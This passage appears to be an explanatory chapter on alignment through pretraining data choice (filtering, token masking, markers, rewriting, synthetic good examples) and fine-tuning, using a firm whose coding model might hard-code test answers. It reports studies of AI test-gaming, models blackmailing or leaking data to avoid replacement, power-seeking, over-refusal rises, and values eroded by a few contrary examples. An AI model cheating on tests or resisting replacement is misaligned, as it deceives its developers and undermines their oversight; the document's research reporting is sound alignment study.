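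Both approaches would benefit from more data on careful drivers who travel different roads to different destinations and have some reason to hurry. A lawful driver who is late for a train shows how fast one can go without breaking the rules. Such examples add skilled actions to the support and are better evidence of where the limits are.

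## Choosing the data a language model is pretrained on

The driving company knows who drove in each log. A developer who pretrains a language model on trillions of tokens of web text has no similar record of who wrote the text, but can still choose which text the model learns from.

Suppose the software firm is collecting public code and discussion for pretraining. One programmer on a forum explains difficult bugs better than almost anyone else, but also recommends hard-coding the expected output to get past failing tests. The firm could remove this programmer's posts, but it would lose the explanations. It could rewrite the posts, which would preserve only the skill that the rewriter understands. It could keep the posts and mark the bad advice, or leave them unchanged and add other documents that show good conduct.

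### How a filter works, and its two errors

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter to keep a model from learning biology that is useful for weapons. For safety, they used related but fairly harmless biology as a stand-in. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on these stand-in topics to make a word list. The filter keeps any pretraining document with fewer than two of the terms, which covers more than 90% of documents. The rest go to a classifier, a small model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, which estimates the probability that a document is about the unwanted topic. The filter removes the document if that probability is above a threshold. Running the classifier on these documents took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

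Two numbers describe a filter's errors:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{harmful documents removed}}{\text{all documents removed}},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{harmful documents removed}}{\text{all harmful documents}}.$$

A filter with low precision removes good documents that the model could have learned skill from, while one with low recall leaves harmful documents in. Suppose the firm has a million documents, of which 20,000 teach cheating, and its word list catches 19,000 of those. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier removes 20,000 documents, of which 16,000 teach cheating. Precision and recall are both 80%, so the firm loses 4,000 good documents and misses 4,000 bad ones. At a threshold of 0.2, it might remove 45,000 documents, including 18,500 bad ones. Recall rises to 92.5%, but the firm now loses 26,500 good documents. No threshold catches the 1,000 bad documents that the word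 list missed.

The documents that a filter for cheating removes by mistake will mostly be about testing and debugging, which are the ones the firm most wants. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, saw a mild version of this when they filtered out medical content. Their models got slightly worse at biology but no worse at other sciences or the humanities.

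Harmful text that the filter misses can also matter a lot. Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels at random, and even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They could partly compensate by lowering the threshold for removing text and training a larger model, which can relearn the wanted skills from the good text that remains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists further difficulties, including cost, cultural bias and the many languages of web text. It also notes that whether a text is harmful depends on context. This is a particular problem for the software firm, because a post on how to rewrite a test may teach either cheating or maintenance.

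### Filtering part of a document

A filter that removes whole documents is too coarse for the forum programmer, whose posts mix good explanations with bad advice. Rathi and Radford's filter works on single tokens. This is weighted cloning again, with a weight of 0 for flagged tokens and 1 for all others. The model still reads the flagged tokens as context but doesn't learn to produce them. A stricter version also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder, so the model never sees the original token.

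They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill. For the same loss of medical skill, token filtering damaged biology skill less than document filtering did. Token filtering also became more effective as models grew. When placeholders replaced the filtered tokens, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

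One likely reason is that models can learn from short passages. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. A document filter would have to throw away a lot of English text to remove those phrases.

Token filtering seems promising for the forum programmer, but the experiment covered a subject with its own vocabulary. "Catheter" is a medical word wherever it occurs, whereas a line of code that returns 42 is cheating only if 42 is the answer to a test. The classifier uses the text on both sides of each token, which would help, but it would need to identify what the program does as well as its topic.

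### What removal does to skill

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering out unwanted biology. Their strongest filter used only a word list and removed about 8% of the documents. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about that biology when the researchers separately measured the probability the model gave each possible answer. The researchers found no loss of unrelated skills. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had failed after less than a tenth as much training.

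However, the filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when a passage in the prompt supplied it. A coding agent with web access could look up a trick that its developer had filtered out of its training data.

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried removing data for a skill that is harder to isolate. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the model's weights. On a test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of tasks and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3%, so the cuts undid only about a sixth of the improvement.

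This did not test filtering in a fresh pretraining run, because the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The base may already have contained much of the knowledge. Most of the hacking skill could also plausibly have come from ordinary programming, since finding a flaw in a program requires much the same understanding as fixing it. The released model was still a very good programmer, scoring 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

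*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether unsafe skills can emerge from harmless data that a filter has approved. It also notes that the results of filtering depend on how it is implemented, since one attempt had no effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss.

Removing posts about cheating from the pretraining data would hardly affect whether the software firm's model can cheat. A model that can repair a program and its tests already has the skills to cheat by editing the tests. Removing the posts might change how often the model produces the idea.

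### The case for keeping bad text

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on knowledge, which is precise and comes from few documents, but not on propensities such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests, which need no special knowledge. Removing bad text may even be counterproductive for propensities.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with toxic language. They trained models with one billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts, with the 4chan share ranging from 0 to 25%. They then tried to make each model less toxic by asking it to be respectful, training it on pairs of better and worse answers (*preference training*), or *steering* it. Steering means finding a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to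 toxicity and pushing the activity the other way while the model writes.

The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one of their two tests, where lower is better.

| Control applied after pretraining | Clean data | 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

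The toxic data made the uncontrolled model more toxic, but it also made every kind of control more effective. Strong steering noticeably damaged the models' ability to predict ordinary text, and the model trained with toxic data suffered more. But weak steering made that model less toxic than strong steering made the clean one, with much less damage. Above 10% toxic data, the steered models became more toxic again.

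Li and colleagues explain this by how networks store concepts. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the network's activity, and a network with more concepts than dimensions has to let some directions overlap. They define the *entanglement* of concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other,

$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|,$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length 1. If toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with, say, discussion of minority groups, then pushing activity one unit away from toxicity also pushes it 0.8 units away from that discussion. In a toy network, giving a rare concept more training data reduced its entanglement. In the larger models, simple classifiers could detect toxicity from internal activity more accurately after training on 4chan text.

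Rathi and Radford's results seem to contradict this. They taught their filtered models to refuse medical questions, and the version with placeholders refused about twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing more ordinary questions. Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered model only had to recognise unfamiliar words. Toxic text consists mostly of familiar words, so a model not trained on it lacks this clue. Their filtered models were also worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, which would matter if a developer wanted different rules for the two. The model with document filtering learned the refusal task badly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

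Cheating on tests is more like toxicity than medicine, because the words are ordinary and the problem is how the author uses them. This is a reason to keep some examples of it in the data, at least if the firm is confident it will control the model afterwards. If the firm releases the weights, a user can turn the steering off and get the more toxic model in the table's first row.

### Marking the bad parts

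A marker lets the model learn from bad text and also tells it which text is bad. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, developed an early version called *conditional training*. They split each document into segments $x^1,\dots,x^n$, such as sentences or lines of code, and gave each one a score $R(x^i)$. A segment that scored at or above a threshold got a "good" marker $c^i$ in front of it, and any other segment got a "bad" one. The model then learned to predict the markers and the text together, by maximising

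$$\log \pi(c^1,x^1,\dots,c^n,x^n).$$

When someone uses the model, the developer inserts the "good" marker first, so the model produces the kind of text that followed that marker in training. The model still learns about code from the forum programmer's bad advice, but it learns to associate that advice with the "bad" marker.

In models with 124 million parameters, conditional training cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The researchers also tried using it to reduce private information in the output and to make Python code follow layout rules. It was the only method that gave one of the best available trade-offs between good conduct and general ability on all three tasks, although filtering the data produced tidier Python. Marking the data from the start worked at least as well as ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same scores. Marking segments worked much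 better than marking whole documents. This is encouraging for cases where an author's skill and violations are a few lines apart.

These models were tiny by current standards. Li and colleagues later compared two ways of labelling toxicity in pretraining text with their own approach. After training, they prompted the labelled models with the label for non-toxic text. These models scored 19.0 and 22.0 for toxicity, much better than the clean model's 41.4 but slightly worse than the 16.3 that weak steering achieved with unlabelled toxic data. Labelling also worsened ordinary prediction slightly more than their approach did.

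Markers have a weakness if the weights are public, because a user can insert the "bad" marker to ask for the bad conduct. They also depend on the same imperfect classifiers as filters, but a mistake does less harm because the model still learns some skill from a good passage with the wrong marker, whereas a filter would remove the passage entirely.

### Rewriting, and combining several methods

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined filtering, rewriting and marking to pretrain a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text for harm from 0 to 5 with two classifiers and kept the higher score to miss less harm. A language model then rewrote harmful text in formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures, producing about 100 billion tokens. For example, one web page showed a postcard of a 1920 lynching with little besides a caption and a prompt to join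 the conversation. In the rewritten version, a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong.

They also turned the most harmful texts into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, and turned some of those into articles about ethics. Finally, they inserted a tag into harmful passages during pretraining. When the model generates text, a search procedure favours continuations that make the tag unlikely.

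Together, these steps cut the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%, with no loss on standard benchmarks, although the model refused harmless requests somewhat more often. This result is for the combined steps, so it isn't evidence that rewriting alone would work. O'Brien and colleagues later retested some of the models and found that the filtered versions didn't consistently resist further harmful training better than unfiltered ones. The models also remained vulnerable to prompts containing several examples of bad behaviour.

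O'Brien and colleagues also tried rewriting. They had a model rewrite the unwanted biology documents to make them false, hoping to teach harmless errors in place of dangerous facts. Adding the rewritten documents gave no convincing improvement over filtering, and often raised scores on the tests of dangerous knowledge. They suspect that the false documents still made the model more familiar with the subject, which helped it guess at multiple-choice questions.

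Rewriting the forum programmer's posts would probably be easier, because the firm wants to keep the facts and change only the advice. But the rewritten posts can be only as good as the model that rewrites them. Maini and colleagues used a model with 8 billion parameters, which can explain a postcard well enough but might garble an expert's account of a difficult bug.

### Adding examples of good conduct

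Developers can also leave the bad text in place and add good text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), focusing on conduct that people often attribute to AI systems, such as deceiving their developers or seeking power. They suspected that a model trained on many stories and articles about treacherous AI might behave the same way when told it is an AI.

They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One model had unfiltered data. For another, they used a word list to remove text about AI. The list flagged any document that mentioned an AI laboratory, a technical term such as "large language model" or a fictional villain such as HAL 9000. It also flagged documents that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "kills". This removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents,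 which they replaced with random documents from the remainder. The list was designed to miss almost nothing, so it also flagged irrelevant documents, such as a podcast transcript about a networking course.

The other two models were trained on unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of all tokens. Other language models wrote these documents as research papers, news reports, textbook chapters and stories. For each of 2,671 scenarios, there were roughly 2,800 documents in which an AI acts well and about as many in which it acts badly. One model was trained on the first set and the other on the second.

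The researchers tested the models with two-option questions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The 2,671 "article" questions were the scenarios behind the synthetic documents. Another 1,503 "textbook" questions had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect generalised. The table gives the share of questions on which the model chose the bad action. All four models then went through the same fine-tuning and preference training. The last column shows the results after that training, with a prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

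| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Good examples had by far the largest effect, and it persisted through later training. Bad examples had a small effect on the article questions and none on the textbook questions. Filtering also helped, although the benefit shrank after later training. This complicates O'Brien and colleagues' suggestion that filtering doesn't work on propensities.

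Surprisingly, the model with bad examples behaved better after later training than the unfiltered model, choosing badly 21% of the time. Tice and colleagues suggest, as Li and colleagues do, that familiarity with bad conduct makes it easier to train away. But when they added the bad examples only during midtraining or just after it, the models chose badly 42 to 43% of the time after later training, worse than the unfiltered model. Each condition had only one training run, so it's hard to know how much weight to give these results.

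Adding the good examples late worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. One model was trained on them only after midtraining, in an extra billion tokens, half of them synthetic. It chose badly on 1% of article questions at first and 9% after later training. A developer can therefore try the method on an existing model, which takes much less training than starting from scratch.

The average score on seven capability tests fell from 49% to 45% when the good examples ran throughout pretraining, and to 47% when they came late. The fall was uneven, with losses of 11 percentage points on each of two reasoning tests. But the model with bad examples lost 12 points on one of those tests, so good values probably didn't cause the losses. A model that combined filtering with good examples did about as well as the unfiltered one on both reasoning tests but lost 11 points in mathematics. The losses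 may be partly random variation between runs.

The results on conduct have clearer limits. The synthetic documents closely resemble the tests, and stories with kind AI characters in everyday settings worked much less well. In the tests, the model also only says which action it would take and never gets a chance to act. The gains lasted through further training on harmless Python and quiz data, but didn't protect against *emergent misalignment*, in which training on narrow bad examples causes broad bad behaviour. After fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all four models gave extreme answers to unrelated questions.

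The good examples also come to about 5.5 billion tokens, which is not a small trusted set in the usual sense. People would find it hard to check them all, so the developer has to trust the models that wrote them. A related method, model spec midtraining, starts from a written account of the values a model should have.

### When skill and violation share a document

Suppose the software firm's data includes a malware manual, a long debugging thread with one line that hard-codes an answer, and an ingenious exploit. The best way to handle each depends on how closely the skill and the violation are connected.

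Removing the malware manual makes sense if the firm doesn't want that skill or can get the useful parts elsewhere. The results for biology suggest that removal can then be thorough, with little downside. Removing the whole debugging thread would waste a lot of skill to get rid of one line. Masking that line, or marking it as bad, keeps the rest. Marking is better if the firm wants the model to recognise cheating later, and masking is safer if users will have the weights.

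The exploit is the hardest case, because the same lines show both the skill and the violation, so no filter can keep one without the other. The firm could rewrite it as an explanation of the flaw and how to fix it, but a reader who understands the fix can usually work out the attack. With a marker, the firm would keep all the skill but have to rely on the model not to use it in the wrong context. Selective gradient masking is meant to confine what the model learns from such text to a part of the network that the developer can delete.

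Some bad habits are spread thinly across many documents. If thousands of programmers each cut corners slightly, a classifier has little to detect in any one document, and a strict one would flag most of the code. Adding good examples is more promising here, especially if they show a programmer who is tempted by a shortcut on a hard problem but solves it honestly. Many of Tice and colleagues' documents have this form, with an AI that considers the bad action and decides against it. Also filtering the text about AI reduced bad choices after later training from 9% to 7%, a small improvement for discarding about a tenth of the data.

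## Giving a pretrained model its values from a small trusted set

Whatever text the software firm chooses for pretraining, the model will probably be able to write both honest repairs and cheats. The firm's few dozen honest transcripts are far too few to teach it programming, but they may not have to. Language models usually get their skill from pretraining on the crowd's text, and a much smaller trusted set then teaches them which of their abilities to use.

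### The standard recipe

The recipe begins with *supervised fine-tuning*, which is behavioural cloning on good responses that people have written to a range of requests. The model then writes several responses to each of many further requests, and people rank them. Developers use these rankings to train a *reward model*, which gives each response $y$ to a request $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. Its training minimises

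$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{better}})-r(x,y_{\text{worse}})\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

so a gap of 2 between two scores means that people should prefer the higher-scoring response about 88% of the time.

Finally, reinforcement learning looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model after supervised fine-tuning. The second term works as it does in SPiRL, the skill-learning method, but here its purpose is to limit how far the policy can exploit mistakes in the reward model. The best policy is again a reweighted version of the starting one, proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$.

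Suppose that after supervised fine-tuning the firm's model cheats on 60% of hard problems and repairs the program honestly on 40%, and that the reward model scores honest repairs 2 points higher. With $\beta=1$, the honest share rises to 83%. But if the model assigns honest repairs zero probability, no reward can raise it. The recipe is therefore better at changing how often the model uses its existing behaviours than at adding new ones.

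Rankings suit the firm better than demonstrations. A reviewer can often approve of a repair that they couldn't have written, so trusted people can pass on their standards without matching the model's skill. But they have to notice cheating, because a reviewer who misses a hard-coded answer will teach the reward model to score such answers highly.

OpenAI's InstructGPT made this method well known. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 requests for supervised fine-tuning and 33,000 for the reward model. About 40 contractors wrote and ranked responses. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had no such training.

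*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used far less data, fine-tuning a model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no reward model. This taught the model to be a good assistant. In 43% of comparisons, its answers were at least as good as those of GPT-4, then the leading model. Only 13 of the examples concerned safety, and the model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive requests, but to only 6 of the 10 among them that had malicious intent.

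### Does fine-tuning only select?

Zhou, Liu and colleagues explained their result with the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training". Under this hypothesis, fine-tuning mostly teaches the model which style or format to use. If this is right, a small trusted set can be enough because it only has to show the model which part of what it has already learned to use.

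The hypothesis is hard to test while "knowledge" and "format" remain vague. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these words with a measure of length. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P):\ \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\},$$

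the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target when it can use the model. The hypothesis then says that for many difficult tasks, this length is small. Nobody can compute the exact minimum, so they searched for short programs made of a prompt, some compressed training examples or a small set of changes to the weights.

The programs they found were surprisingly short. The pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about as long as a short paragraph, raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A program the size of an image raised it to 78.4%, and longer programs hardly improved on that.

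Critics of the hypothesis, including Raghavendra and colleagues (2024), found that performance on many tasks keeps improving as fine-tuning data grows. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that a short program can be enough for a good score even if the best score needs a longer one. For one smaller model, mathematics performance levelled off only when programs reached about 6 gigabytes. The reply seems fair, but it makes the hypothesis a matter of degree, since the definition doesn't fix how short the program or how good the score has to be.

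*Represented but misread* (2026) finds that the hypothesis holds for how a model represents a text but not for the model as a whole, because in some models fine-tuning reduced the information available at the point where the model gives its answer. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) defends a strong version of the hypothesis, in which no later training can bring out a capability that pretraining never provided. Reinforcement learning is hard to reconcile with this claim, since a model that practises a task can find strategies that no text contained.

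Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested mathematics, translation and following instructions, but not values. By the same arithmetic, values might be both easy to instil and easy to lose. If pretraining had taught a model a thousand kinds of character, ten bits would be enough to pick out the honest programmer, and ten different bits would pick out another character.

### What the examples leave open

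A small set may also be consistent with several different characters. The problems in the firm's honest transcripts are mostly easy, so the model has little to gain by cheating. The transcripts therefore fit both a rule of never cheating and a rule of cheating only when the honest repair is too hard.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show in *Model Spec Midtraining* how much such ambiguity can matter. They first trained two copies of a model on synthetic documents about a *model spec*, a written statement of values, using a different spec for each copy. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, in which an assistant stated preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. One spec explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other by a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first model preferred cheaper options in art, transport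 and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Because the fine-tuning data was the same, the difference came from the explanation each model had learned from its spec documents.

Developers use this effect deliberately in model spec midtraining. They write a spec, have a language model expand it into varied documents, and train the pretrained model on these documents before fine-tuning it. The documents explain what the model should do and why, and the fine-tuning examples then show it acting that way.

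Li and colleagues tested the method on a more serious problem, in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that the company may replace it. The model can try to prevent this by, for example, leaking company data or putting an employee in danger. The spec explained why fear of replacement can distort judgement, and the fine-tuning examples were ordinary short conversations unlike the test. Documents and fine-tuning together cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning about the spec, without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%.

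With the documents, the models also needed 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data to reach similar results, depending on the model and on whether the examples included written reasoning. The whole trusted set was still large, because the documents in this comparison came to 41 million tokens, but the spec is the main part that people have to write and check carefully.

The documents' advantage may disappear with more fine-tuning data. When Li and colleagues used up to 80,000 examples with written reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents as with them. Both versions took almost no harmful actions, so the test could no longer measure a difference between them. A harder test might show a remaining difference or confirm that enough reasoning examples make the documents unnecessary.

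With a spec that contained only rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted a rule to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules cut this to 12%, and explaining the values behind the original rules cut it to 2%.

Explanations also helped when Anthropic put them directly into the examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant could have misbehaved but didn't. The rate of misbehaviour on similar tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on 3 million tokens of advice to *users* facing ethical dilemmas worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of the test-like transcripts, and probably generalised better. This suggests that the firm should collect a few dozen transcripts that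 explain why the programmer refused a shortcut before it collects thousands more in which the programmer simply doesn't take one.

### When a few examples point the other way

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) looked for conditions under which training a model on documents stops shaping its behavior. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages and can either follow a charter of fair rules or choose the cheapest crew. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the fair crew was also the cheapest. When the fair crew was later not the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Another copy, trained instead on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers, chose the cheapest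 crew 92% of the time, so the documents again determined how the models generalized from ambiguous examples.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the assistant clearly favoured the opposite value. The first model now followed the charter 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. In ordinary conversation, the model that had stopped following the charter still knew it and endorsed it about as often as before, so asking a model about its values would not have revealed the problem.

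This is a serious problem for the software firm. If undetected cheats were about as common in its fine-tuning data as Khalifa and colleagues found them to be in their copied solutions, the cheats could outweigh a large collection of documents about honesty.

The documents also helped less with rules that the fine-tuning examples never showed. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the examples. Training on the documents raised the largest model's compliance with those clauses from 19% to 53%, and a smaller model's from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents only described these clauses and didn't demonstrate them. So a spec can help with situations that no example covers, but it isn't a reliable substitute for examples.

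The dispatch game is simple, and most results come from single training runs. The researchers also expect that leading companies have better versions of the method. These results conflict with Li and colleagues' less than they seem to, because Li and colleagues paired their documents with clean examples of the conduct they wanted. Baines and colleagues also found that documents help when they agree with the examples.

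### How far good conduct spreads

OpenAI tested whether rewarding good conduct in one area improves conduct in others. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) listed fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, caution about irreversible harm and openness to correction. A language model generated difficult conversations that tested these traits in twelve fields, each with criteria for a good response. The researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and compared it with a model trained for the same amount on the usual data alone.

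The model with the new data did better on 44 of 53 conduct tests, with an average improvement of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model was significantly worse on 3. It did no worse on any capability test, and its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a software repair benchmark, rose from 23.4% to 30.5%.

In a stricter experiment, the replacement data came only from health conversations. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On coding tasks that no honest program could pass, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. This is a large transfer from medical advice to programming, and the reverse of emergent misalignment, though the model evidently still cheated a lot.

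The reward was responsible for these gains. When the researchers used the same conversations as in the main experiment but rewarded general helpfulness instead, the model didn't improve significantly on any of the ten tests they checked. Part of the gain may come from caution, because refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the tests of conduct and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. But among questions that both models answered, the new model did better on 19 of 20 tests.

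Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may share something with the training data. A test for cheating and a conversation about an invented medical citation can both depend on a general tendency towards honesty. Such a shared tendency would help the firm, because it could reward honesty in tasks its reviewers understand well and expect some of it to carry over to repairs they can't easily check.

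### The pull of pretraining

A model can learn good conduct and then lose it in later training. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that fine-tuned models behave somewhat like a stretched spring. When the researchers trained these models further, their conduct worsened quickly until it was close to that of the pretrained model, then changed much more slowly. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models pretrained on more data.

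Their explanation treats a language model as a way of compressing its training data. A model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits, and a model of limited size has to divide its capacity among all the texts it learns from. Let $\Delta$ be how much the model's fit to a dataset worsens when it learns a little new data. Ji and colleagues derive that

$$|D_{\text{pretraining}}|\,\Delta_{\text{pretraining}}\ \propto\ |D_{\text{trusted}}|\,\Delta_{\text{trusted}},$$

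where $|D|$ is the size of each dataset. If the pretraining data has 10 trillion tokens and the trusted set 10 million, the fit to the trusted set worsens roughly a million times as much.

The derivation assumes that the model compresses all the data together, whereas a real model learns from the pretraining data first and the trusted set later. Dataset size alone can't explain why 164 examples outweighed 190 million tokens in the dispatch experiment. Those examples came later and had the same form as the test, and both probably matter. Pretraining may also have favored profit, since the charter lost much more influence than profit did, and ordinary text plausibly makes profit-seeking the more familiar motive.

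A model can also fall back on behavior it learned in pretraining even without further training. Kutasov and colleagues think this is why earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed people in tests. Most of the models' training in good conduct had consisted of chats, so when they worked as agents, they behaved as AIs often do in fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

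### What later training erodes

Training a model to be more useful can erode its values even when the new data contains nothing objectionable. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) chose compassion for animals as a value that ordinary training neither teaches nor opposes. They trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model on a few thousand documents that linked AI assistants with concern for animals, and another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. On a test of 26 questions, the first scored 76.8% and the second 40.4%.

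They then fine-tuned both on ordinary instructions. After 2,500 examples, the model trained on documents scored 47.9% and the other 41.7%. After 5,000, they scored 52.2% and 51.7%, so the advantage had nearly disappeared. The other model's score rose by 10 points, which suggests the test partly measures skill at answering questions. The initial comparison also favoured the documents, which contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens.

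The subject of the later training makes a large difference. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a model that had been trained on similar documents and scored 60.2% on 30 English questions about animals. Fine-tuning it on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness cut the score to 35.7%. When they fine-tuned it on 5,000 coding examples instead, it scored 65.2%, which isn't significantly different from the starting score.

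This result may not hold for every value a firm wants to preserve while adding programming skill. Seawell and colleagues suggest that coding did little damage because it has little in common with compassion inside the network. Honesty about software tests has a great deal in common with coding, so coding practice might disturb it more. Reinforcement learning also appears to do more damage than fine-tuning. On a larger set of questions in several languages, the model scored 30.3% after reinforcement learning on coding and 15.4% after reinforcement learning on helpfulness. Before either, it had scored 38.6% on the non-English questions and higher on the English ones.

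Training a model to reason step by step can cause similar problems. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared instruction-tuned models with versions that had further training to reason. In models fine-tuned on written reasoning, the average toxicity score rose from 17.7% to 41.9%, and accuracy on simple moral questions fell from 59.1% to 25.7%. However, these models refused 82.7% of the moral questions, which were harmless, up from 0.5%, so the lower accuracy doesn't show that their moral judgement got worse. Models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning had a smaller rise in toxicity but the largest rise in stereotyping.

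### Values before skill, after it, or throughout

If later training erodes values, developers might teach them last, as the standard recipe does, so that no skill training follows. But by that stage the model may have practised cheating through many rounds of reinforcement learning, and a few trusted examples have to undo the habit. They may not undo it fully, because fine-tuning on trusted examples can leave misbehaviour that only certain prompts trigger. Users who train the model further could also still erode its values. Seawell and colleagues cite earlier work in which ten adversarial examples were enough to compromise a model's safety training.

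Teaching values first could shape how the model interprets its later training, but the evidence that those values last is mixed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an experiment with three copies of a model similar to o4-mini, a reasoning model. One copy was trained on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs, a second on the same amount about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason about mathematics, code and other questions, with no safety training.

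On questions that resembled the documents, the first copy still behaved best and the second worst. On more realistic chats, both copies trained on documents about AI conduct did at least as well as the third, with little consistent difference between them. All three had similar average scores when working as agents. The documents may have made the topic of AI conduct more familiar without giving the model a lasting preference for either side.

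Kutasov and colleagues had better results when they trained values first. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have) and on stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of the constitution documents also lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmlessness, which the documents also encouraged. The result therefore doesn't show that the values would survive long training on passing software tests, where cheating can earn reward.

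Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the mixed results may also be due to when the documents were added. Tice and colleagues added theirs before the model learned to follow instructions, and their gains survived later training, whereas Brazilek and Tidmarsh added theirs afterwards. Timing can't be the whole explanation, because Seawell and colleagues started from a base model and helpfulness training still eroded its compassion.

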